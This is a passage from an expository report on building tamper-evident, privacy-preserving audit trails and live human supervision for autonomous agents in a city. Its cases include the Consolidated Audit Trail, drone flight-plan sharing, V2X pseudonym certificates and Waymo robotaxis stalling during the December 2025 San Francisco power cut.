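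McPherrin cites an estimate of about $10,000 a year for one of the newer logs running on a single server. The cost of the older logs is disputed. MerkleMap, a service that refuses to support the new design, quotes Let's Encrypt in *Static Certificate Transparency* as putting the annual cost at "approaching seven figures", but argues that $200,000 should have been ample. Either amount is small next to the budget of a large city's traffic department.

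Cities may find the incentives behind certificate logging harder to copy than the technology. Browser makers decide which logs count and consult others about rule changes. In *Discussion*, for example, DeBlasio (2025) asked on behalf of Google's Chrome team whether anyone objected to dropping the requirement for one log of the old type. Certificate authorities comply because an unlogged certificate is nearly useless. A fleet operator could create the same pressure by programming its cars to reject any route without a log's timestamp. The navigation company would then have to log each route before a car could follow it. But this works only for things that somebody wants to use. It would not expose a missing assistance request, because nobody would be waiting to check that the request had been logged.

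### Whether a blockchain would do better

A blockchain is also a chain of hashes, with the difference that many computers hold copies and follow a procedure for agreeing on each new block of entries. Calvaresi, Mualla and colleagues, in *Explainable Multi-Agent Systems through Blockchain Technology*, distinguish permissionless blockchains, in which anyone may take part without giving a name, from permissioned ones, in which a membership service decides who may write. The main differences for an audit trail are these:

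| | Transparency log with witnesses | Permissioned ledger | Public blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | One operator's server, plus light work for witnesses | A server and a full copy for each main member | A fee for each transaction, which rises with demand |
| Delay | From none to about a day, depending on the design | Usually seconds | From seconds to about an hour before an entry is secure |
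| Governance | Whoever decides which logs to accept | An agreement among the members | The network's developers and operators, whom a city can't instruct |
| Privacy | The log can publish hashes alone | Members can read entries unless someone encrypts them | Everyone can read entries |
| Main danger | Equivocation, if nobody compares roots | Collusion among members | Permanent disclosure of something private |

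A public blockchain could not hold the city's full event log. Each second, Bitcoin handles fewer than ten transactions, while the invented city produces 50,000 events. But the blockchain could hold a root every hour, which would take 24 small transactions a day and give everyone the same copy to compare. Several witnesses publishing the roots would do the same job. In all three systems, personal data should stay outside the permanent record because someone may later have a right to have it erased.

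A blockchain adds agreement among strangers on a single order of events. Digital money needs this to stop people from spending the same coin twice, but an audit trail rarely does, because each agent writes its own log and the messages between agents already give a partial order.

The case for a ledger is stronger when agents trade with each other. Tumminelli and Battle (2018), in *A smart contract model for agent societies*, consider drones that offer delivery services and subcontract them to other drones. A *smart contract*, a program that runs on the ledger, would govern these exchanges and make it possible to tell who was responsible for a parcel. With many small owners and no common employer, a shared record of who accepted which job would be useful. It still couldn't establish that the parcel arrived, because the ledger would rely on a drone or customer to report the delivery.

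Calvaresi and colleagues apply the idea to drones in smart cities and to firefighting. A drone that finds a forest fire has no time to explain itself fully to the control centre, so they propose that the centre rely on the drone's reputation, stored on a blockchain. *MAS, DAO and DLT* (De Gasperis and Facchini, 2024) outlines a structure in which participants vote on matters such as admitting a new agent, and the ledger records the result.

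These three proposals are designs and scenarios. None describes a ledger that a city or fleet has put into service, and none reports field measurements. The closest to practice is De Gasperis and Facchini's earlier demonstrator, which tracked tax credits. This evidence is a poor basis for choosing a blockchain over a type of log that browsers rely on every day.

### Secure hardware and copies held by receivers

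A chip in the vehicle can make it harder for the operator to rewrite entries between published roots. The private key never leaves the chip, which also holds a counter that can only go up. The chip signs each entry's hash together with the next number. Once it has signed entry 5,041, it will not sign another entry under that number, even for the car's owner.

The chip signs whatever the car's software gives it, so a signature doesn't prove that an entry is true. Other hardware can check that the software is unmodified, but as Haeberlen and colleagues point out, this also requires a trusted operating system and an organisation to certify everything. The operator also has physical possession of the chip and may be able to destroy it or, with enough skill, extract its signing key.

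The simplest measure is for every organisation to save the signed messages it receives. This needs no shared infrastructure, and the sender only has to agree to sign its messages. However, it covers only messages between organisations, and much of what matters in the junction case happened inside the fleet operator.

### Lies, silences and stolen keys

Even a perfect proof of integrity shows only that an entry has not changed since the log-keeper committed to it; the entry may have been false from the start. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a gale in a light breeze. Only a nearby station or a satellite image would expose the error. If a sensor at the junction wrongly reports that the traffic lights are working, the signature on its report is still valid, and an investigator needs data from a camera or a passing car to reveal the error.

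Agents and people can also communicate through side channels, which are routes the log does not cover, such as the telephone in Lamport's example or the timing of ordinary messages. If two colluding participants exchange a message that leaves no trace in what they send to honest participants, PeerReview does not detect it.

FOSDEM's *Sigsum detecting rogue signatures through transparency* (2025), a talk about a public log of signatures, considers an attacker who has stolen the key a software company uses to sign its updates. If users accept only signatures that are in the log, the attacker has to publish the forged one there. The company can then notice a signature it never made, although the log does not prevent the attack.

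An event that nobody logged is the hardest to find, because there is no record for a hash to protect. Three simple practices help. Numbering entries consecutively makes a careless deletion visible as a gap. Signed receipts prevent a receiver from denying that a message arrived. If other parties kept what they received, an investigator can compare their logs with the suspect log and list the matching entries that should be there but are missing.

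### The deleted request for assistance

Suppose that car 417 kept a hash-chained log and signed its messages, and that it wrote these entries at the junction (all invented):

| Number | Time | Entry | Copy outside the fleet operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,040 | 12:03:10 | Car stops | None |
| 5,041 | 12:03:12 | Car requests assistance from the operator's desk | None |
| 5,042 | 12:03:13 | Car notifies the city that it has stopped, citing request 5,041 | City has the notice, with a signed number and hash |
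| 5,043 | 12:03:20 | Car asks the navigation agent for another route | Navigation company has the request, with a signed number and hash |

The desk leaves the call unanswered for several minutes. Afterwards, someone at the fleet operator deletes entry 5,041, and the operator tells the city that the car lost its connection in the power cut and never called for help.

If the operator removes the entry, the numbers jump from 5,040 to 5,042. If it also renumbers the later entries and recalculates the chain, the log looks complete, but the notice to the city no longer has the number and hash that the car signed. Replacing the entry with a harmless one also fails, because the hash of entry 5,042 depends on the original 5,041. When the investigator asks for a stretch of log that matches both the city's hash and the navigation company's, the operator cannot produce one without restoring the request.

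The two hashes prove that the log has changed, but not what the missing entry contained. For that, the investigator turns to the notice in the city's log. The car signed this notice one second after the event, and it records that the car had requested assistance. The navigation company's copy matters because the city has its own interests in the dispute, and the company is unlikely to have helped it falsify evidence.

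The operator would do better to claim that a disk failed and that it has no log for that afternoon. In PeerReview's terms, it would then be suspected but not exposed, and the signed notice would still undermine its claim that the car never called.

Even the restored request would not show when someone at the desk opened it. No message about the opening left the company, so no outsider has a hash that covers it. To protect such entries, the city has to require, before the next power cut, that the assistance system send its roots to outside witnesses every few seconds.

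## Joining records from different organisations while protecting privacy

Published roots let an investigator check the fleet operator's log, but they contain none of its entries. To reconstruct the six minutes at the junction, the investigator has to combine entries from four organisations. The combined records would also show where the robotaxi's passenger got in, which address the ambulance was heading for, and how many calls each assistant handles, which would be useful to a rival fleet operator.

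There are three main ways to combine records:

| Arrangement | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Central store: every organisation sends its records to one place | One search covers everybody, mismatches show up early, and records survive if a company deletes its own | One break-in exposes everything, officials can watch everyone, and somebody has to pay |
| Local logs: each organisation keeps its records in a common format and must answer queries | Most data never leaves the organisation that collected it | Answers can be slow or incomplete, and nobody sees patterns that cross companies |
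| Independent intermediary: a trusted body collects records for an agreed purpose, joins them and passes on only the result | Competitors don't see each other's data | Everyone has to trust the intermediary, which can join only what it receives |

US airlines use the third arrangement. They send flight data to MITRE, a non-profit company, which looks for hazards across the industry and reports them without naming airlines. This works well for studying shared hazards, but an investigator at the junction needs the names of the organisations involved.

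For federated settings, where several organisations share agreed rules, Reid and colleagues recommend a version of the second arrangement. Each member signs the records of what its own agents did, which commits it to that version of events, and a shared identity scheme makes it possible to join the members' records. Because nobody can recall data once another organisation has it, Reid and colleagues also want members to map in advance which data they will share and to agree on a joint response to leaks.

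Another of their controls would suit log queries. An agent works only with placeholders, such as "customer ID", and separate software replaces a placeholder with the real value only if the recipient is allowed to have it. The fleet operator could then answer most questions about the junction without naming its passenger.

Reid and colleagues also recommend pooling some data across all members, because each member may be unable to see a harm that arises from many agents together. For example, no single company would know that a power cut had stopped 300 cars across five companies' fleets. A count of stopped cars from each fleet would show this without sharing anyone's trip data.

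### The flash crash and the Consolidated Audit Trail

The largest test of a central store comes from finance. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, an event known as the flash crash. Reid and colleagues put the temporary loss at roughly $1 trillion and name trading algorithms as a contributor. Thomases writes in *A Step in the Right Direction* that dozens of regulators worked for four months, sifting through separate audit trails to explain a few hours of trading.

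The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, found that its staff couldn't accurately rebuild the exchanges' order books from those trails. The SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012), which ordered a replacement, explains why. To find out who had traded, regulators had to ask individual brokers. The replies covered only completed trades, with dates but no times, and one customer could appear under different names at different brokers. Reconstructing a day's trading in one share could take hundreds of requests, and complete replies took days or weeks.

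Those logs were kept locally by organisations that had a duty to answer queries. The logs failed largely because they lacked essential fields and common identifiers, so the flash crash is weaker evidence against local logs in general than it may appear.

A second system, run by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokers' self-regulatory body, did record orders and times but left out activity on the exchanges. FINRA ran more than 150 automatic checks on each report and rejected nearly 425,000 reports a day, but firms had to correct only contradictions within their own reports. If one firm reported sending an order that another firm had no record of receiving, neither had to resolve the mismatch, and it stayed in the data permanently. The same kind of mismatch would occur if the city sent a closure notice that the navigation company never logged.

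The SEC proposed a single audit trail 20 days after the crash. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the exchanges and FINRA reported that they had finished it in July 2024, 14 years after the proposal.

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) covers orders for American shares and listed options. Exchanges and brokers report when an order originates, passes from one firm to another, changes, or ends in a trade or cancellation. CAT's central computer joins these reports in a "daisy chain". Suppose broker A passes an order to broker B, which sends it to an exchange. A and B report the same identifier for the first transfer, and B and the exchange report another for the second. The computer matches these identifiers and gives the whole chain a single number.

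The trace IDs described earlier work only if every service passes the same number along, whereas a daisy chain requires each firm to agree only with its immediate neighbours. If firm B reports nothing, the store still holds firm A's report of sending the order and the exchange's report of receiving one, so the gap is visible. Matching the reports takes time. Until the SEC relaxed some deadlines in 2026, regulators received the final chains five days after the trade, which is soon enough for an investigation but too late for someone who has to stop an agent.

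### Clock tolerances, volume and cost

Exchanges must keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of the American national atomic clock, and brokers must keep theirs within 50 milliseconds. The limit for events that people enter by hand is one second. The CAT NMS Plan's *Standards for Self Reporting Deviations of Clock Synchronization Standards to FINRA CAT* (2020) also requires firms to report their own failures. A broker must report if a clock drifts by 100 milliseconds even once, or breaches the normal limit ten times in 24 hours while recording events.

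Two brokers' clocks could both be within the 50-millisecond limit and still differ by 100 milliseconds. In Markets Media's *SEC Tightens Clock Sync Mandate*, the analyst David Weiss objects that the limit is far too coarse for trades that take less than one millisecond. A 100-millisecond difference matters little on a city street, where a car moves only a metre or two in that time. A city could copy both the limit and the duty to report clock drift. Investigators could use the drift reports to identify which timestamps to distrust.

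The planners badly underestimated how much data there would be. They expected about 14.6 trillion records a year. The SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026) gives these figures for what arrived:

| Year | Events | Cloud computing fees |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 109 trillion | $136 million |
| 2023 | 116 trillion | $128 million |
| 2024 | 154 trillion | $135 million |

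In 2016 the SEC estimated that the whole system would cost $55.8 million a year to run. The first budget for 2025 was about $249 million, more than four times as much. Savings reduced it to $188 million by November, and the 2026 budget is about $156 million. Newsfile's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce the Costs* (2026) lists deleting all data older than three years among the cost-saving measures.

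The invented city, with 50,000 events a second, would produce about 1.6 trillion events a year, roughly 1% of the CAT's volume in 2024. At that year's cloud fees of about 88 cents per million events, this would cost around $1.4 million. The city would also need staff and software to match the records. The operating company's fees made up $54 million of the CAT's $188 million budget, and such costs would not shrink in proportion to the number of events.

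### The disputes over privacy and funding

The original plan required the CAT to collect customers' names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers. The SEC dropped the social security numbers in 2020 and exempted the names, addresses and birth years of Americans in 2025. In January 2026 it ended the collection of these details for all customers and approved deleting those already stored.

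The CAT still holds a code for each customer, which lets regulators follow one person's trading across several brokers. To find out who the person is, regulators have to ask a broker, which has ten business days to reply. The CAT therefore now combines two arrangements, with events in the central store and identities in local records.

This has not satisfied every critic. The American Securities Association says the earlier collection of personal details violated the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which restricts government searches. A class action disputes the SEC's authority to require the system. The SEC has asked the public what controls would stop someone at a regulator from using the data to target a person out of political or personal hostility. A code makes such targeting harder, but anyone who learns whose code it is can read that person's whole trading history.

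The exchanges and brokers have meanwhile disputed who should pay. In 2025 Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, won a lawsuit over the funding scheme. FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* explains that a federal appeals court struck down the scheme mainly because the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their share on to brokers. In March 2026 the SEC approved a temporary scheme that splits the cost for each trade equally among the exchange or other self-regulatory body, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. Opponents challenged it in court eight days later.

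On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed to take over the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* reports that the SEC still considers the CAT necessary but thinks its 29 joint owners have made it hard to administer. Firms would report much the same data to the SEC or its contractor. Congress would fund it, though the SEC recovers its budget through fees that the exchanges are likely to pass on. Comments are open for 60 days after official publication, according to the SEC's announcement in Newsfile's *SEC Issues Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). An earlier report, Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of consolidated audit trail*, said no change was expected before late 2027.

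SIFMA, the brokers' trade association, had asked for this in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, where it complained of privacy risks, cost overruns and insular decisions. FINRA (2026), whose subsidiary runs the system, defended the need for a consolidated trail. Apart from the class action, the dispute is now mostly about who should control the database and pay for it.

### How much of this a city could copy

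The most useful practice to copy is having both sides of an exchange report it. If the city reports every closure notice it sends, and every navigation company reports each one it receives, a computer can list the unmatched notices even if no ambulance has got stuck. The city should also keep names out of the shared records from the start, and settle who pays before anyone builds the system.

Other parts of the CAT depend on conditions that cities lack. The SEC can require every exchange and broker to report, but the city can't require the navigation company to report anything unless a law gives it that power. The CAT also tracks electronic orders, which pass from firm to firm with an identifier, so both firms can report each transfer. The car delayed the ambulance without exchanging a message with it, so there is no transfer to report.

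Location data is also harder to disguise than trading data. If a code replaces a passenger's name but the record shows a trip from the same house every weekday morning, the address still identifies the passenger. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied the phone records of 1.5 million people, which gave locations only to the nearest mast and times only to the hour. Four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95% of the people.

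The CAT's access rules also restrict the data to regulators and exclude private litigants. If a city adopted the same rules, people who were harmed, such as the ambulance patient, could not use the records in a lawsuit.

For these reasons, a city would do better to keep detailed records local and share only an index of who holds which records, as drone operators already do.

### How competing drone companies share flight plans

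Delivery drones from different companies use the same airspace without a central controller. Each operator relies on a *service supplier*, which may be its own software department or a separate company. The suppliers are often competitors, but they have to know about each other's flights in order to avoid collisions. F3548-21, a standard published by ASTM International, specifies how they exchange plans:

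1. A supplier describes a planned flight as blocks of airspace, each with a start and end time.
2. It asks a shared *discovery service* which other flights or airspace restrictions overlap with those blocks. The discovery service returns identifiers and the addresses of the suppliers that hold the details, but not the details themselves.
3. The supplier requests the details directly from those suppliers. Each reply includes a version code.
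4. The supplier resolves any conflict and registers its own flight, submitting the version codes it collected. If a code is missing or out of date, the discovery service rejects the registration.

The fourth step resembles the rule that every route should cite the latest closure notice its sender had logged, but a computer enforces this step before take-off. A supplier can't later claim that it never received the current plan, because it could only have obtained the code from the supplier that held the plan. Several organisations can run synchronised copies of the discovery service, so no competitor has to control it.

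The standard also gives suppliers a common structure for their logs. Suppliers record the messages they exchange with other suppliers and the time of each request and response. They also record what they told the drone's operator, what the operator entered, and where the drone flew. For each attempt to plan a flight, they record which versions of other plans they knew about and which details they failed to obtain. An investigator would most want that last field from the navigation company.

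This federated arrangement works because the participants need each other's data to fly safely. Companies have used it commercially in the Dallas suburbs since 2024, when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Wing and Zipline operate in the same airspace with shared flight plans. In August 2025 the FAA proposed general rules for long-distance drone flights, including certification for companies that provide such services.

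European rules have applied since January 2023 in airspace that a country designates as "U-space". Certified suppliers there must authorise flights and exchange information with each other. They must keep operational data for at least 30 days, or longer if an accident investigation needs it. That is long enough for a collision that everyone notices, but too short when a patient's injury only becomes clear months later.

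A city could adapt the fourth step for roads. Navigation companies would fetch the current version of the closure feed from the city, and fleets would program their cars to reject any route that did not cite that version. The city would not need to know where any car was going. The scheme would not cover cars with human drivers, just as hobbyists may fly drones without filing a plan.

### Certificates that hide a car's identity

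Some cars can broadcast their position and speed about ten times a second so that other cars can avoid them. Receivers have to check that each message comes from a genuine vehicle. But if each car signed its messages with one permanent certificate, anyone with enough roadside radios could track it all day.

*A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht et al., 2018) describes the American solution. Each car has a stock of *pseudonym certificates*, which prove that it is a genuine participant without identifying it. It has 20 for each week and switches between them every few minutes. A three-year supply is 3,120 certificates.

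The system divides the knowledge needed to link these certificates among several bodies. A registration authority knows which car asked for certificates but can't see the finished ones. A certificate authority makes them without knowing which car they are for. Two *linkage authorities* supply numbers that make it possible to connect a car's certificates later, and each authority knows only half of every number. In simplified form, where H is a hash function and E an encryption function:

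- Seed for this week = H(seed for last week)
- One authority's half for certificate *j* = E(seed for this week, *j*)
- Linkage value in certificate *j* = first authority's half ⊕ second authority's half

The symbol ⊕ stands for a way of combining two numbers so that neither half alone reveals anything about the result. If a car starts to broadcast false positions, the authorities have to cooperate to shut it out:

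1. Other cars report the suspicious messages to a misbehaviour authority.
2. The certificate authority looks up the linkage value and finds the request that produced the certificate.
3. The registration authority identifies the car that made the request and refuses to issue it more certificates.
4. The two linkage authorities release the car's seeds for the current week.
5. The misbehaviour authority publishes both seeds. Every other car can then calculate the linkage values of the offender's remaining certificates and ignore its messages.

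Two published seeds can cancel thousands of certificates. Because hash functions can't be reversed, the seeds don't reveal where the car went in earlier weeks. An investigator looking into an incident from last month would therefore need the linkage authorities to release an older seed, and the rules should specify in advance who can request one.

Changing certificates does not guarantee privacy. If one certificate disappears and another appears a few metres further on, at the same speed, an eavesdropper can guess that both belong to the same car. Björn Wiedersheim and colleagues showed in *Privacy in Inter-Vehicular Networks* (2010) that an eavesdropper with receivers along the whole route could follow most cars in this way. The system has also had little use on the road. American regulators proposed in 2017 to require the radios in new cars, but withdrew the proposal in 2023.

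The division of knowledge is still worth copying in a city's log. One body could hold the event records, labelled with a new code for each trip, and another could hold the list that links codes to passengers. An official at either body who wanted to follow a particular person would need help from someone at the other.

### The dispute over scooter data in Los Angeles

Los Angeles took a more direct approach to scooters. In 2018 its transport department developed the Mobility Data Specification, a common format for rental companies to report on their vehicles. To get a permit, companies had to tell the city almost immediately where each trip started and ended, and supply the route afterwards. The city wanted this data to enforce limits on scooter numbers and find scooters that blocked pavements.

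The data did not include riders' names, but the companies and civil liberties groups argued that people could often work out who had made a trip. When Jump, which Uber owned, withheld the real-time data, the city suspended its permit, and Uber sued in March 2020. That June, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation sued separately on behalf of riders, arguing that the collection was an unreasonable search.

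In *Sanchez v. Los Angeles Department of Transportation* (2022), the federal appeals court for the western states ruled against the riders, holding that a rider has no reasonable expectation of privacy in location data knowingly given to a scooter company. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant for a person's phone location history. The appeals court treated that case as different because people carry phones everywhere but choose to rent a scooter for a single trip.

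The court dismissed the case before hearing evidence about how easily the city could identify riders. Its ruling therefore establishes only that the US Constitution permits this kind of collection, at least in the western states. Whether the city needed the data is a separate question. It needed to know where each trip ended, but not the route, to find badly parked scooters, and it needed a count for each district to check the limits on scooter numbers.

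A city designing an audit trail can apply the same test to every field. In the junction case, nobody needs to know the passenger's destination, so the shared record could cover only the car's time in the neighbourhood.

### Erasing data from a log that nobody can alter

European data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased in some circumstances, but removing an entry from a tamper-evident log breaks its chain of hashes. Engineers therefore usually keep personal data in an ordinary database, where they can delete it, and put only a hash of it in the log.

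A plain hash is not enough. Suppose that the log contains the hash of a passenger's ten-digit phone number. There are at most 10 billion such numbers, and a good graphics card can calculate 10 billion hashes in about a second. Anyone could try every number until one matched. The fingerprint therefore has to include a long random number:

- Commitment = H(random number, personal data)

While the database holds both the data and the random number, an investigator can check that nobody has changed the data since the log-keeper made the commitment. If the operator deletes both, the commitment remains and the hash chain stays intact, but nobody can check a guess at the data against the commitment without the random number. The operator must therefore delete every copy, including backups and copies sent to others.

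It is uncertain whether deleting the secret behind a hash counts as erasure in law. In its 2018 guidance on blockchains, the French data protection authority said that deleting the secret came close to the effect of erasure, but left open whether the two were equivalent. The European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines of 2025 treat such hashes as personal data, at least while somebody has the means to link them to a person. In September 2025, the EU's highest court ruled in a dispute between the European data protection supervisor and a banking authority that coded data is not automatically personal for a recipient who cannot realistically identify anyone. The ruling helps the argument that commitments are not personal data for the witnesses who hold them, but the court was not considering permanent logs.

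The rest of the entry may be a bigger privacy risk than the commitment. An entry without a name can still show that trip 88213 (an invented number) started outside a particular house at 11:48. The log-keeper can also replace the exact place with a commitment, and leave only the district and the type of event readable.

An organisation can also use privacy as a justification for erasing evidence. European law exempts data from erasure when someone needs it for a legal claim or must keep it by law. When an incident occurs, the system should therefore suspend deletion of the related records. It should also log every deletion, with the reason and the name of the person who approved it.

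### Trade secrets and zero-knowledge proofs

Companies have commercial reasons to withhold records. A rival could learn where demand is highest from a month of robotaxi trips, and a navigation company's routing method may be its main asset. Investigators can often work without this sensitive information. To determine whether the navigation agent had received notice of the closure, an investigator needs the agent's inputs and route, but not its routing program. If the program matters, an independent expert can examine it under a duty of confidentiality and report only the finding.

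Another option is a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in the 1980s. If the fleet operator's log contains commitments to the time of each call for assistance and the time when someone opened it, the operator could prove that every call that day was opened in under 30 seconds, without disclosing how long any of them took. *Bulletproofs* (2018), a method by Benedikt Bünz and colleagues, can prove that one committed number lies within a given range using less than 700 bytes.

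Proofs about complicated programs take much more computation. In *zkLLM* (2024), Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang proved that a language model with 13 billion parameters had produced a particular output, without revealing the model. Each proof took up to 15 minutes on a powerful graphics processor. Later systems may be faster. At 15 minutes per proof, a company could not attach one to every route, but it could produce one for an investigation of a single disputed decision.

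Zero-knowledge proofs therefore have more serious limitations than speed. Like a signature, a proof does not show that the underlying data is true. If an assistant clicks "open" on every call at once and reads them later, the proof that the 30-second rule was met will be valid but misleading. The parties also have to express the rule mathematically, which is easy for "within 30 seconds" but so far impossible for "with reasonable care". And a proof covers only what someone thought to check, while investigators often find the cause by reading entries that seemed irrelevant. For now, these proofs are better suited to routine checks between incidents than to investigations.

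### A joined record of the junction

Suppose that the four organisations keep local logs in a common format and agree to answer one query about the junction, for events between 11:55 and 12:15. The city's closure notice is version 312 of its feed, and the car's trip is number 88213. Their replies might look like this (all details are invented):

| Organisation | What it supplies | Identifier for joining | What it withholds |
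|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance service | Route request, and positions within 500 metres of the junction | Closure 312 | Patient's name and address |
| City | Closure notice and the state of the signals | Closure 312 | Records of other streets |
| Navigation company | Route, the closure version it cited, and the delivery receipt | Trip 88213 and closure 312 | Routing program and other customers' requests |
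| Fleet operator | Car's log and the assistance queue | Trip 88213 | Passenger's name, pick-up point and destination |

Each reply includes proofs that the entries belong to the log whose roots the witnesses signed. Only the navigation company's entries contain both identifiers, so the investigator cannot join the closure to the trip without them. The fleet operator's contract with the navigation company must therefore require the company to answer such queries.

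Even with all four replies, no identifier connects the robotaxi to the ambulance. The investigator has to match them by place and time, so the ambulance service has to release its positions near the junction.

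## Supervising and stopping agents while they run

The ambulance crew could not wait a week for four organisations to answer a query, as an investigator can. They needed someone at the fleet operator to notice that one stopped car mattered more than the others, and to have the power to move it.

People supervise agents in three main ways. They approve each action before the agent takes it, they wait for the agent to call for help (supervision by exception), or they watch totals across all the agents and step in when something looks wrong. Most organisations need a mixture, because the methods fail in different circumstances:

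| | Approval of each action | Supervision by exception | Monitoring of the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Grows with the number of actions | Grows with the number of calls for help | A small team at all hours |
| Time | The agent waits before every action | The agent waits only after it calls | The team has minutes before a local problem spreads |
| Information | The proposed action, its likely effects and the alternatives | What the agent senses, and its question | Counts from every fleet and controller, and the normal levels |
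| Typical failure | Reviewers approve without checking | Many agents call at once, or an agent does not notice that it is in trouble | Organisations withhold data, or the team cannot order anyone to act |

### Approving every action

If a city's signal controller adjusted 500 junctions every two minutes and a person needed 30 seconds to check each change, the city would need 125 people checking at all times (these figures are invented). Having a person approve each action therefore suits actions that are rare, serious and not urgent, such as installing new driving software across a fleet or cutting off power to a district.

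Someone also has to decide what happens if nobody answers an agent's request. A request to install software can lapse, but a car waiting for an answer in the middle of a junction is already doing harm.

Critics including Santoro object that a person who approves outputs at the end of a long chain provides oversight in name only. Santoro also argues that audits and approvals come too late, because the designers have already fixed the system's goals and trade-offs. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), reviewed 41 such policies and argued that people mostly cannot perform the oversight they require. Part of the reason, which Lisanne Bainbridge identified in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), is that automation takes away the routine work that keeps people skilled but leaves them the hardest cases.

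A city can check whether the objection applies to its own reviewers by mixing some bad proposals in with the real ones. It can then measure how many of the bad ones the reviewers reject and how long they spend on each proposal. If they approve everything within a few seconds, the approval step is not a useful safeguard.

Santoro's remedy is for officials to set limits before deployment, while the design can still be changed. They would define what a system may optimise, which data it may use, when it may act without a person, and what drop in performance would force a review or a shutdown. But nobody can write limits for every situation in advance, so people still have to supervise agents while they run. Robotaxis often have the opposite problem to the nominal human oversight Santoro describes, because the car will not move until someone answers.

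### How remote assistance works

Waymo's remote assistants respond to requests from its cars rather than watching them continuously. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a car requests advice when its driving system is uncertain how to proceed, and the system then uses or rejects the assistant's answer. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. About half worked in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Only a specialist team in the United States could move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

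Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, though Human Progress notes that they have since loosened the rule. Such ratios mean little unless we know how often the cars request help. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven American companies for that figure, and all of them refused to provide it, according to the office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

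Markey's office was also worried about connection delays. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. Such delays matter for Tesla, whose staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour, but much less when a stationary car is waiting for staff to answer a query, because it may take far longer for someone to become free.

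Assistants can also be wrong. All seven companies assured Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Yet federal investigators found that a Waymo had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an assistant gave it incorrect information.

Supervision by exception depends on the agent recognising when it needs help, and a car that misreads a situation may not request it. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes a Waymo that tried to drive past a rolling roadblock, in which a police car weaves across a freeway to hold back traffic. This was one of the incidents that led California to ban the company's cars from freeways in November 2026.

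### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The utility company said the main outage began at 1:09 p.m. (Smart Cities Dive, 2025). About 130,000 customers were without power at its peak, and many traffic lights went dark.

Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. In some cases, a car first requests confirmation from an assistant before proceeding. In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) says this worked without notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. the requests far exceeded their usual volume, replies slowed, and some cars waited at dark junctions for a reply. Waymo had begun returning cars to the depot at about 3 p.m. because of power cuts at its own facilities. At about 5:55 p.m. it suspended its service and stepped up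 efforts to park the cars or call them back.

The city's account is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the fire, police and emergency departments. Fire service records show three emergency responses that Waymo cars obstructed:

- At about 2:20 p.m., a Waymo was blocking traffic near the burning substation, and firefighters had to move it so that more crews could get through.
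- An ambulance set out at 5:14 p.m. and met a disabled Waymo on the way. City staff called the company's hotline for emergency services at 5:28 and again at 5:55 to ask when help would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
- At 5:32 p.m., firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, and the city sent the robotaxi companies a message to avoid the area. It sent another five minutes later. A Waymo still blocked one of the fire crews, and at 5:53 a dispatcher was still on hold.

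Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline, totalling two hours and 36 minutes. One call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The dispatchers were also handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. Waymos blocked public transport in seven of the reported incidents, and one city transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

### How many cars stalled

Waymo reported that 829 of its robotaxis spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and logged 1,593 stoppages, an average of nearly two each. The Voice of San Francisco also points out that some cars must have stopped more than once. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, writes that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled, but that figure counts stoppages, not vehicles.

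A stoppage here means that the car stops for at least two minutes and cannot continue without outside help. Waymo says the count includes some ordinary traffic delays, and that the company cannot always tell afterwards whether the help was necessary. The figure therefore doesn't show how many cars blocked a junction because of the power cut.

The car eventually drove on by itself in over 96% of the stoppages. SFCTA counts at least 63 manual retrievals. A Waymo spokesman told KQED that the company's own roadside staff or tow trucks made 62 retrievals and emergency workers made two (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026), but the city's records show that emergency workers moved a car at least four times. Some of the retrieved cars were parked out of the way, so the number of retrievals is not a count of blocked streets.

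### Waymo's explanation and fixes

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days after the power cut, blamed a backlog of confirmation requests. Waymo's cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals on the day of the cut, but the company had designed its confirmation rule for a smaller fleet and smaller outages.

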